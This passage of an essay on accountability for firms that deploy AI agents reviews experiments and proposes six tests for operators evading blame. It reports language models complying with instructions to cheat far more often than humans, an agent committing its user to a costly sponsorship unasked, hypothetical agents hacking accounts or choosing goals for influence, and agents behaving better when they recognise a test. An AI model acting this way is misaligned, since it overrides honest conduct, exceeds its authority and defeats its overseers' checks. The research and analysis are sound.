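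Participants did not choose dial settings at random, although the share counted as honest was close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only "maximize accuracy" as honest, so a random choice would have had a one-in-seven chance, or about 14%, of counting as honest. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants cheated as much as they could, far more than the one in seven expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

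Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how bad it feels to ask for a lie. Many people who would like the extra money don't want to see themselves as dishonest. They can turn a dial towards profit, which is a respectable aim, and leave the machine to work out the dishonest part, but writing a rule that a roll of two should become a six is hard to regard as anything but lying. Even explicit rules reduced honesty by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers had not expected, so having a machine make the false report may itself ease the conscience a little.

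An instruction to "raise recoveries" is like a dial set to profit. In case B of the debt-collection example, the firm expects threats but does not have to order them explicitly, and the experiment suggests that many people who would never give the order in case A might give this instruction. The firm also has a better excuse than the participants did. The only way to increase profit in the die-roll task was to misreport the rolls, whereas a collection agent can raise recoveries by sending polite reminders at a better time of day. A manager can therefore half-believe that the agent will find an honest method, and some managers who begin in case C may gradually move into case B without making a decision they would recognise as dishonest.

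The chance to be vague may matter more than whether the agent is a machine. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

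A fourth experiment replaced the dice with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Here they did want slightly more cheating from machines, intending them to declare an average of 82.9% of the income, compared with 85.0% for human agents. Nobody tested whether a profit dial would have the same effect when a human employee reads the setting, but sales targets have long led employees to misbehave in ways that no manager requested in writing.

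### Whether the agent goes along with it

A dishonest instruction does no harm if the agent refuses it. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people and to the language model GPT-4, and paid the people a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Nearly all the people and machine agents followed honest instructions. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% of the machine agents. In the tax experiment, 26% of the people and 61% of the machine agents complied with such instructions. The difference remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions intended for people and vice versa.

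One obstacle an operator may want to avoid is its dependence on other people's cooperation. Here, more than half the people refused to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. A firm that replaces such people with compliant software will get more dishonesty from the same orders, even if its managers become no more dishonest.

The researchers then added a warning to the instructions for GPT-4 and three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. One warning said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the strongest said that the model was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. They put each warning either in the system-level instructions, which a company normally uses to set a model's general behaviour, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4 mostly became honest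 whichever warning it received. In the die-roll task, the three newer models usually kept cheating unless the strongest warning came at the end of the user's message.

That is a poor basis for a general safeguard, because somebody has to foresee each kind of misconduct and specifically forbid it. This is less of a problem in debt collection, where the law already lists much of what collectors may not do. A supplier could automatically add a ban on threats to every instruction, as the researchers did with their warnings. If the supplier did not, the firm in case B would have no reason to add one.

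Operators can also choose an agent for its record. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people select an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A firm that keeps whichever collection agent brings in the most money could do the same without giving any instruction.

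These studies don't measure how often real companies would cheat. The most anyone could gain by lying about the dice was 25 cents, and the loss fell on the researchers' budget, although cheating in the tax experiment took money from a charity that most participants supported. The participants were Americans recruited online who acted alone, with no colleagues to object and no risk of prosecution. Larger sums would tempt people more, but a real risk of punishment would deter them more, so the size of the effect in a business is unknown.

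Developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to agents on sale at the end of 2026. The results for explicit rules, training data and the dial do not have this weakness, because those experiments used simple programs and the change was in what people asked the programs to do.

### Blame for the user, the AI and the developer

Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026) reports five studies of how observers judge the person behind an AI system. British and American participants, recruited online, read a short story in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. The user in these stories sets the AI to work, as an operator does. Participants rated the system and its user from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how far each had caused the loss and how much each was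 to blame.

The second study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI decided for itself. In one story, the user ordered it to make money by hacking accounts, which is misuse. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and it chose hacking. In a third, it also chose the goal, because it had concluded that money would give it more influence. The last two stories show misalignment, in which an AI does harm that nobody asked for.

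| What the user decided | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The goal and the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The goal only | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

The ratings for causing the loss followed the same pattern. So people judged the user far more leniently once the AI had chosen the method, but whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no further difference. People blamed the AI a good deal even when it followed an explicit order, though less than they blamed a human. In a role-swapped version, a human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received a rating of about 87.

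Adding more parties reduced the user's blame further. When the story mentioned a developer that had skipped its security tests, participants judged the user significantly less harshly but rated the AI about the same. In another study, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a software tool that carried it out. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when the user had asked only for money, but there was no such reduction when the user had ordered the hacking.

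The user's conduct had not changed, and participants rated blame on separate scales, so they could have given everyone the maximum. They seem to have treated blame as a fixed amount to share out, the "pie model" that Zimmerman and Blomberg reject. This result should be read with caution because it compares separate groups of participants, and those who read about the divided system were on average nearly eight years older. If the effect is real, an operator could look less guilty just by describing its agent as a collection of components.

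Participants also distinguished less between careless and knowing developers than the law does. One developer found in testing that its AI could attack banks and released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Another never ran the tests. Participants rated the two about equally responsible for causing the loss and about equally blameworthy. A criminal court might treat the first as reckless and the second, unless it was wilfully blind, as merely negligent.

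### Studies that point the other way

Results from other experiments differ on whether using an AI protects people from punishment. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found no such advantage when the machine only gave advice.

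In one experiment, people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while a charity received 40. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had kept everything without receiving advice. When the person had followed selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.33 points if it came from an AI and 4.35 if it came from a human, about a fifth less in both cases. They considered the decision-maker more responsible after AI advice than after human advice, but did not punish them more.

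The two results are compatible if handing over a decision matters more than listening to a recommendation, since someone who takes advice still visibly makes the choice. If so, a manager who approves each message an AI drafts should expect less leniency than one who lets the agent send messages unread, even though reading them is more responsible.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, report a result that seems to contradict the idea that an AI shields people from blame. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, they described a two-member lending team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without making clear which member was at fault. Participants held a human team member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points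 on a 100-point scale, even when they imagined themselves as that team member. The researchers attribute this to a belief that an AI has less autonomy at work than a person does. They had not preregistered the studies, meaning they had not publicly committed to an analysis plan beforehand, but the effect appeared in all four.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what the AI had decided, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause uncertain. When people don't know who made the mistake, they apparently assume the human was in charge. An operator that wants people to blame its agent therefore has to persuade them that the agent acted on its own.

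The human in the lending team is also an employee, not the bank. The studies did not measure blame for the employer, so they don't show that the organisation behind an AI system receives more blame. They may show how easily a "moral crumple zone" forms around whoever works beside the machine.

### When jurors cannot blame the AI

A court cannot make an AI system pay, so any fault jurors would assign to it has to go elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied where it goes. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm, including a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault.

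At first, 36% of participants put some of the blame on the AI in at least one case. They did this most often in the two cases that the researchers had written so that the company helped cause the harm.

Three participants began with identical answers about the leaked manuscript but revised them differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
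| One participant's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The remaining participant's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The revision that put the company's share of fault at 55% gave it the AI's entire former share. The revision that put it at 47% increased all the remaining parties' shares in proportion. The participant who settled on 30% assigned the company less fault than before, even though there was one fewer party to share it.

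In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim, the user or both. Proportional scaling explains many of these, but in 27% the victim or user received more than scaling would produce. The sample is small, and real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another before deciding. Even so, the result matters for rules like California's section 1714.46, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Such a rule keeps blame from going to the AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the blame will go to the operator instead.

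Small shifts in how fault is divided can be expensive for victims. In most American states, a victim's own share of fault reduces her compensation, and in a few, any fault can eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect everything they are owed from any one party that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, however small the share of fault the jury assigned it. When they explained rules of this kind to participants and showed them the financial consequences, few participants moved anyone's share across a legal threshold.

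### Less blame and less responsibility

In Zurich, the people handing out punishment knew who had delegated, who had chosen and what each stood to gain, so ignorance cannot explain why they spared the dictator. They may have been right that leaving the choice to a free person makes one less responsible, as Gewirth's principle of the intervening action implies, or they may have just focused on whoever acted last. The experiments by Paharia and colleagues support the second explanation, since a considered belief that indirect harm is less bad should survive reflection. But even unanimous leniency would show only what people believe about responsibility, and those beliefs could be mistaken.

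How participants instructed the machine did not change what they were responsible for either. A participant who set the dial to maximum profit and one who wrote a rule to report every roll as a six both wanted the extra money and used false reports to get it. Turning the dial may have felt less like lying, but that feeling did not reduce the control, knowledge or freedom to choose that most accounts of responsibility require.

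Vague instructions may also hide less than people hope. Writers said that about a quarter of the written instructions asked for cheating, but independent readers put the figure at 40%. A dial setting has no wording to interpret, but it leaves a record, and Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. Keeping such records makes it harder for a firm to attribute its own choices to the algorithm.

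Carro and Lagnado's ratings roughly indicate how much blame the firm in case B could avoid by concealing what it expects. The user who ordered the hacking received a blame rating of 87, and the user who asked only for money received 50. Much of that difference is deserved, because the second user asked for nothing wrong. The firm in case B gives the same innocent-sounding instruction, so outsiders who know nothing else will probably judge it the same way. None of the stories includes a user who asks only for money while expecting the AI to steal it, so the ratings do not show how much of that leniency would remain if people learned what the firm expected.

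## Tests for deployment meant to evade accountability

A firm that tells its AI agent to "raise recoveries" may expect it to threaten debtors, may never have considered that risk, or may have taken every reasonable precaution against it. An investigator needs evidence beyond the instruction to tell which is true. The six tests proposed here are one way to look for that evidence. They combine existing legal doctrine with research on intention, delegation and blame, but no court or legislature has adopted them.

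1. Substitution: would the operator be responsible if a human employee had done the same thing with the same instructions and access?
2. Barrier: before the deployment, did a rule or somebody's refusal stop the operator from doing this directly?
3. Purpose: would the deployment still make sense without its accountability advantage, meaning whatever makes the operator harder to blame, sue or prosecute?
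4. Configuration: does the harm fall when someone changes the agent's goal or permissions?
5. Knowledge: did the operator switch off records, avoid checking, or continue after warnings?
6. Answerability: can a victim reach someone able to explain what happened and repair it?

An operator can be responsible for a harm without trying to evade accountability, like the careless firm in case C. The substitution and configuration tests help establish whether the operator is responsible. The barrier, purpose and knowledge tests give better evidence of evasion. The answerability test concerns what the victim can do about the harm, whatever anyone intended.

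### Substitution

One test is whether the firm would have been responsible if a human collector had sent the threats under the same instructions and supervision, with the same list of debtors. If so, using software does not by itself excuse the firm. The relevant evidence includes the agent's instructions, permissions and approval settings, and the rules the firm applies to human staff who do similar work.

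In 2019, the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies recommended that an operator using autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable on the same terms as if it had used people. English law may not go that far. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group with government backing, takes the position that nobody is vicariously liable for what an AI tool does, because the tool is not a person. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* adds that an employer could still be liable for what an employee does when using AI.

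The taskforce has since published its final statement, and Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) report in *New tech old law part 2* that its core conclusions are largely unchanged. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes an important addition on non-delegable duties. An organisation with such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains liable if it goes wrong, which may matter in sectors such as healthcare. A debt-collection firm may have no such duty, so replacing a human collector with an agent could remove one source of liability, though the firm would still be liable for its own negligence. The substitution test shows how much liability the firm has shed by switching to software.

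The result can change if the imagined human is an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor usually specifies only the goal and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies this rule to Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to a contractor's client because he chose the goal and the agent chose the means. Liability might instead fall on whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

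For most operators, an AI agent is more like an employee than a contractor. The debt-collection firm might seek the same treatment as a contractor's client because it also chose only a goal, but it let the agent contact debtors without approval, and it can read the messages and stop them at any time. A contractor also normally has its own business that a victim can sue, which the agent lacks.

Even that comparison may hold the firm to too low a standard. An employer can rely to some extent on a human collector's conscience and fear of prosecution, so instructions that are adequate for a person may be reckless for an AI agent that has neither.

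### Barrier

Every collection firm faces a law against threatening debtors, including the careful firm in case D, so a general prohibition is weak evidence that an operator deployed an agent to evade accountability. Stronger evidence would be a particular obstacle the operator met shortly before deployment, such as its lawyers rejecting a plan for more aggressive calls or two collectors resigning over one. Legal advice, meeting minutes, staff complaints and court orders could all show such an obstacle, and their dates matter as much as their contents.

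The barrier test resembles the evasion principle, under which a court may disregard a company that someone uses to escape an existing duty. The barrier test is broader because it also covers an employee's refusal, which is an obstacle but does not create a legal duty.

Many good uses of machines involve work that people refuse to do. Few people want to defuse bombs or answer a helpline at four in the morning, and giving those jobs to a robot or an AI agent doesn't launder responsibility. An investigator therefore has to find out why people refused. A refusal isn't evidence of evasion if they thought the work was dangerous or badly paid, but if they thought it was wrong, the operator should have to explain why it went ahead.

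### Purpose

The best evidence of a firm's purpose is how it compared its options at the time, especially if it chose between products that differed mainly in how much they recorded. A firm that paid extra for an agent that keeps no transcripts should have to explain why.

Computer scientists have formalized this kind of reasoning. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action not affected it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition and illustrates it with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were certain to pay anyway, so he intends to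 get the money. He would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is a side effect.

More exactly, let *a* be what the person did and *a′* something else they could have done. In simplified form, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set *S* of outcomes such that, for some *a′*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with every outcome in *S* fixed as it would be under *a*),

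and no smaller set within *S* satisfies the inequality. EU is expected utility, which measures how good the person expects the consequences to be by their own lights. Once the outcomes in *S* are guaranteed, the alternative is at least as good, so the reason for doing *a* has gone. The condition about smaller sets keeps out Alice's car. Without it, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car, since guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also remove his reason for the fire.

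The definition uses sets because people often have more than one reason for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Louis, who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch. He wants both dead and would plant it to kill either one. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing each death separately would therefore suggest that he intended neither. He would lose his reason to plant the bomb only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both.

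The purpose test checks whether a firm would still choose an AI agent if the alternative protected it equally well from blame. Consider a hypothetical firm choosing between an agent and a call centre. The agent costs $50,000 a year more, but the firm expects it to save $80,000 in claims because nobody will be able to prove what the firm wanted. This makes the agent $30,000 cheaper overall. If the call centre offered the same protection, it would be $50,000 cheaper than the agent, so the firm is deploying the agent for the protection.

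Suppose the agent saves $300,000 in wages as well as the $80,000 in claims, and nothing else separates the two options. The firm would deploy it even without the protection, so it passes the purpose test. The formal definition still counts the protection as intended, for the same reason that it counts both of Louis's victims. If the firm were guaranteed just one of the savings whichever option it chose, it would still prefer the agent. Only guaranteeing both would remove its reason to do so. The purpose test is deliberately narrower because most companies would be glad to face fewer claims, and a test that caught all of them would be of little use.

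The formal definition also helps with the dispute over whether the firm in case B intends the threats themselves. Suppose somebody else would send the debtors identical threats whatever the firm did. If the firm would then get its money without the agent, it would have no reason to deploy the agent, so the threats are an intended means. Ward and colleagues reach the same result for a robot that buys beans to make coffee. If the threats add nothing to what debtors pay, they are a side effect, like Alice's car, even if the firm is sure they will happen.

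The law is sometimes stricter about side effects. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it can be guilty of murdering the passengers, although their deaths earn him nothing. Ward and colleagues call this "indirect intent" and leave it out of their definition. A firm that knows its agent makes useless threats therefore does not intend the threats under that definition, but it could still be guilty of an offence that requires only knowledge.

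A formal definition can also seem more precise than it is, because its result depends on how someone describes the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. The bystander intends the man's death if the model represents the collision and the death as one event, but only the collision if it represents them as separate events. The debt-collection firm's lawyer could similarly separate "pressure" from "threats" and admit to intending only the pressure.

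The result of the purpose test also depends on what the agent is compared with. The firm deploys the agent for the money if the alternative is collecting no debts, but for whatever it adds beyond a call centre if the firm would otherwise run one. The fairest comparison is with the method the firm would otherwise have used.

### Configuration

An investigator who has the agent and its records can rerun old conversations with different settings. Suppose, in an invented example, that she replays 1,000 conversations with the firm's actual goal, "raise recoveries", and the agent makes threats in 120 of them. She replays the same 1,000 with the goal "raise recoveries by lawful and courteous means", and it makes threats in 10. The share of threats that the firm's choice of goal accounts for is

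(120 − 10) / 120 ≈ 92%.

With samples of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. The investigator could change the permissions in the same way, for example by requiring a person to approve each message that mentions consequences for the debtor.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness starts from the same comparison but uses the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. The percentage of threats attributable to the chosen goal can be high even when the risk is small. If the probabilities had been 0.012 and 0.001, the goal would still account for about 92% of the threats, but the difference would be only 0.011.

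Their measure then reduces the blame if the better action would have required a greater sacrifice, because people do not usually blame Bob for letting Tom die if he could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whoever builds the model partly determines which losses count. An operator should not be able to reduce its blame by counting the money it would have lost by not threatening people.

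The investigator should also choose a comparison goal that a reasonable firm could have used. An agent told never to contact anyone would make no threats, but if that were the standard, every working agent would look badly configured.

Replays can mislead in other ways. The agent may behave better if it recognises a test, and the supplier may have updated the model since the threats. If the agent's messages change, the debtor's recorded replies no longer fit, and someone has to simulate new ones. Pinsent Masons, summarising the UK taskforce's views, reports that an AI's autonomy and opacity can make it hard to understand why it produced a particular outcome, and that courts may need expert evidence on causation. A replay would be open to challenge like any other expert evidence.

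Ward and colleagues ran small experiments of this type on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. They inferred from this change that the model had intended to get the user to seek help. An investigator could likewise tell the collection agent that a debtor has already paid and see whether the threats stop.

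Another of their experiments shows how this method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the method implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence triggered the refusal by identifying the text as instructions for C-4. Any change to an agent's instructions may have effects the investigator did not intend.

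Even a perfect replay measures only the effect of the goal the firm gave the agent. The careless firm in case C might get exactly the same figures as the firm in case B, because both firms gave the same instruction to the same agent.

### Knowledge

Those two firms differ in what each knew or deliberately avoided learning. Useful evidence includes complaints, test results and warnings from the supplier, with the names of the people who received them. It also includes the agent's record-keeping settings and the date of every change to them.

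The knowledge test is broader than wilful blindness, which requires a strong suspicion and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A firm that never looked also fails the test, though its conduct is less serious. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can cover such a firm because, like Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, it can use what a person should have believed.

The test can be unfair to firms that monitor their agents closely, because they collect more warnings, and so more evidence against themselves, than firms that don't look. If a system raises a thousand alarms a day and nearly all of them are false, overlooking a real one is weak evidence against the firm. There can also be good reasons to delete records, such as protecting debtors' privacy. A retention schedule that predates the complaints is much less suspicious than one the firm adopted afterwards.

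### Answerability

This is the easiest test to run because anyone can try to complain. An investigator could contact the firm as a debtor would and record how long it takes to reach a person, and whether that person can see the messages and has the authority to stop them and offer compensation. On Rubel and colleagues' account of responsibility, the person should also be able to explain the firm's reasons in terms the debtor can understand.

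A victim who cannot discover who deployed an agent does not know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* suggests that the law may eventually need to require anyone who deploys a capable agent to do so through a special company, which it calls an A-corp. The victim could then sue the company. Its owners would have limited liability, but the paper argues that they would still be liable under existing doctrines in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. If the company had little money, the victim's chance of compensation would depend on those doctrines.

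A firm can pass this test without being accountable by employing staff who apologise and change nothing, or by presenting a junior employee to take the blame. A small organisation may fail it because it has no complaints department. Failure still harms victims, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to evade accountability.

### The four cases

The definitions of cases A to D do not determine the result of every test, so some entries in the table give only the likely result.

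| Test | Case A: ordered threats | Case B: expected threats | Case C: ignored an obvious risk | Case D: took proper care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible for carelessness | May have to pay, but not to blame |
| Barrier | The law forbade it, and the firm knew what it was ordering | Same law; staff may have refused | Same law, but no attempt to get round it | Same as C |
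| Purpose | Unclear, since a written order gives little protection | May not make sense without deniability | Makes sense on cost alone | Makes sense on cost alone |
| Configuration | Threats fall without the order | Threats probably fall under a lawful goal | Threats probably fall under a lawful goal | May fall, but the firm had no reason to try it |
| Knowledge | Knew | Expected threats; may have avoided records | Failed to check | Checked and found nothing |
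| Answerability | Unlikely, as an honest explanation would be a confession | Unlikely, for the same reason | Possible, but embarrassing | Yes, if it explains its precautions and corrects the fault |

In case A, the order itself is better evidence than any of the tests. The tests are most useful in case B, where purpose and knowledge are the main ways to distinguish the firm from the one in case C. The knowledge test also distinguishes case C from case D.

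The number of tests a firm fails is a poor measure of how badly it acted. The firm in case C might fail the substitution, configuration and knowledge tests without having thought about its own liability, while a firm that fails only the purpose test may have done something worse.

### Operational Agency

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a framework for courts with a similar aim. Courts would use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people who shaped it. The goal built into the system (its "goal-directedness") is evidence of their intent. Its ability to predict consequences ("predictive processing") is evidence of what they could have foreseen. Its safeguards ("safety architecture") are evidence of how much care they took.

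To handle cases with many participants, they draw a causal graph. Each person, organisation and AI agent is a node, and an arrow between two nodes shows that one influenced the other. Each arrow has a label describing the influence, such as a prompt or a design choice, and a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, for how much the influence should matter to liability. Because an AI agent cannot be liable, the court follows the arrows back through it to people and organisations.

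In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents, called ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Suppose the developer rewarded speed above legal compliance, and CreatorBot's only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. Suppose also that CreatorBot's logs show it identified a high probability of infringement and continued. The arrow from the developer would then be heavy and the arrow from the user light. If the user had instead told CreatorBot to bypass the access restrictions on a competitor's research, the user's arrow would be heavy as well. The arrow from CreatorBot to the ScraperBots only passes on the humans' contributions.

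The graph is better than the six tests at dividing responsibility among several parties, since the tests deal with one operator at a time. It could show a supplier, a debt-collection firm and a manager who overrode a filter, and give each a separate weight. The framework is less suited to telling case B from case C. Both firms gave the same goal to the same agent with the same safeguards, so a court would have to base the weight of each firm's arrow on what the firm knew or expected. The framework also has no direct counterpart to the barrier and answerability tests, because an employee's earlier refusal and an unanswered complaint are not features of the AI.

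Mukherjee and Chang would find no fault in case D. They say their regime is not one of strict liability, and that a developer with well-documented safeguards could use the framework in its own defence. But they define an unforeseeable harm narrowly, as one that neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions had flagged.

Their treatment of foresight may go too far. They would count knowledge "embedded" in a model's training data as evidence of what its developer could foresee, and leave courts to work out the limits. A large language model has processed descriptions of nearly every crime people have written about, so on a broad reading almost any harm would be foreseeable. Warnings in an agent's logs are much better evidence because they concern what the agent was about to do. But a developer could reduce its liability by building agents that record fewer warnings, unless courts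 treated the missing warnings as a defect in the safeguards.

### False alarms and operators who learn the tests

A hypothetical charity runs a night-time helpline. Its volunteers refused to work after midnight, so it uses an AI agent. The charity keeps no transcripts because callers want privacy, and it has one part-time employee to handle complaints. If the agent gives a caller dangerous advice, the charity could fail the barrier, knowledge and answerability tests without having tried to evade accountability.

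Such false alarms could outnumber the real cases even if the tests were fairly accurate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 operators deploy agents to escape responsibility, and that the tests catch 90% of them but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. The tests would then flag 45 evasive operators and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be honest. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the possibility that most flagged operators are honest is a reason to respond to a failed test with questions rather than punishment.

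*How to Count AIs* adds that holding a human accountable deters nothing if preventing the harm was impracticable. This is a good argument against blaming the firm in case D, but a weaker one against making it compensate its victims, since compensation has purposes other than deterrence.

Operators who know the tests will try to pass them. The purpose test is the easiest to cheat, because a firm can commission a report on cost savings whatever its real motive. Documents written before anyone raised liability are therefore better evidence of motive than those written later.

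An operator could defeat the configuration test by choosing an agent that makes threats regardless of its goal. If a replay found threats in 120 conversations under both goals, the firm's choice of goal would not explain any of them. The investigator would also have to replay the conversations with a different supplier's agent. If that agent rarely made threats, the investigator would then need to find out why the firm had chosen the agent it used.

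It matters less that firms can learn to pass a test if they have to behave better to pass it. Debtors are better off when a firm gives its agent a lawful goal, reads complaints and lets them speak to someone with authority, even if the firm does these things only to protect itself.

### Missing logs and the burden of proof

Most of the tests depend on records that the operator or its supplier controls. Yao would make the interaction log the main evidence in such cases. This is a timestamped record of the user's inputs and the agent's outputs, actions and intermediate steps. A court would use it to find out:

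- whether a human set an overall goal;
- whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful act;
- whether the act was within the agent's permissions;
- whether the agent did something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting other people, without asking for confirmation.

In the debt-collection example, a log could show that "raise recoveries" led step by step to a threat, which the agent had technical permission to send without anyone confirming it, and did. That would refute any claim that the agent had abandoned the firm's goal for one of its own. But the log might look the same in cases B, C and D, because it doesn't record what managers expected. To establish that, a court would also need the firm's emails, test reports and complaint files.

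If the log is missing, or the operator designed it to record only flattering facts, Yao thinks a court could assume the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it (an "adverse inference"), and could also shift the burden of proof to that party. The EU's expert group similarly recommended that missing logs create a presumption in the victim's favour, which the defendant could rebut. Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to require thorough record-keeping for high-risk systems, since their framework cannot work without it.

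Whoever makes an accusation usually has to prove it. When an AI agent causes harm, this can leave a victim trying to explain a system she has never seen. According to the Law Gazette, the UK taskforce thinks English law is generally well placed to deal with harm from AI, but warns of "liability gaps" where claimants have to prove causation by an autonomous system. The operator is usually in a better position to explain what happened, and it decided what to record.

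A reasonable compromise in civil cases would require the victim to show that the operator's agent probably caused the harm, and to point to some sign that the operator was at fault. The operator would then have to produce its records. If it had none and could not give a good reason, the court could presume whatever those records should have been able to disprove. Shifting the whole burden to the operator as soon as somebody complains would be too harsh, because a small firm could lose a case over a failed hard drive, and operators would have to defend themselves against baseless accusations.

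In a criminal case, the prosecution should keep the burden of proof throughout. If a manager deleted transcripts after a complaint, that is some evidence of what he knew, but a jury should not convict him merely because he cannot prove his innocence.

Yao would apply these consequences to whoever controlled the logging. If a supplier ran the agent and kept no records, the presumption would fall on the supplier, and a firm that rented the agent might escape it. The firm should still have to explain why it chose a supplier that kept no records.
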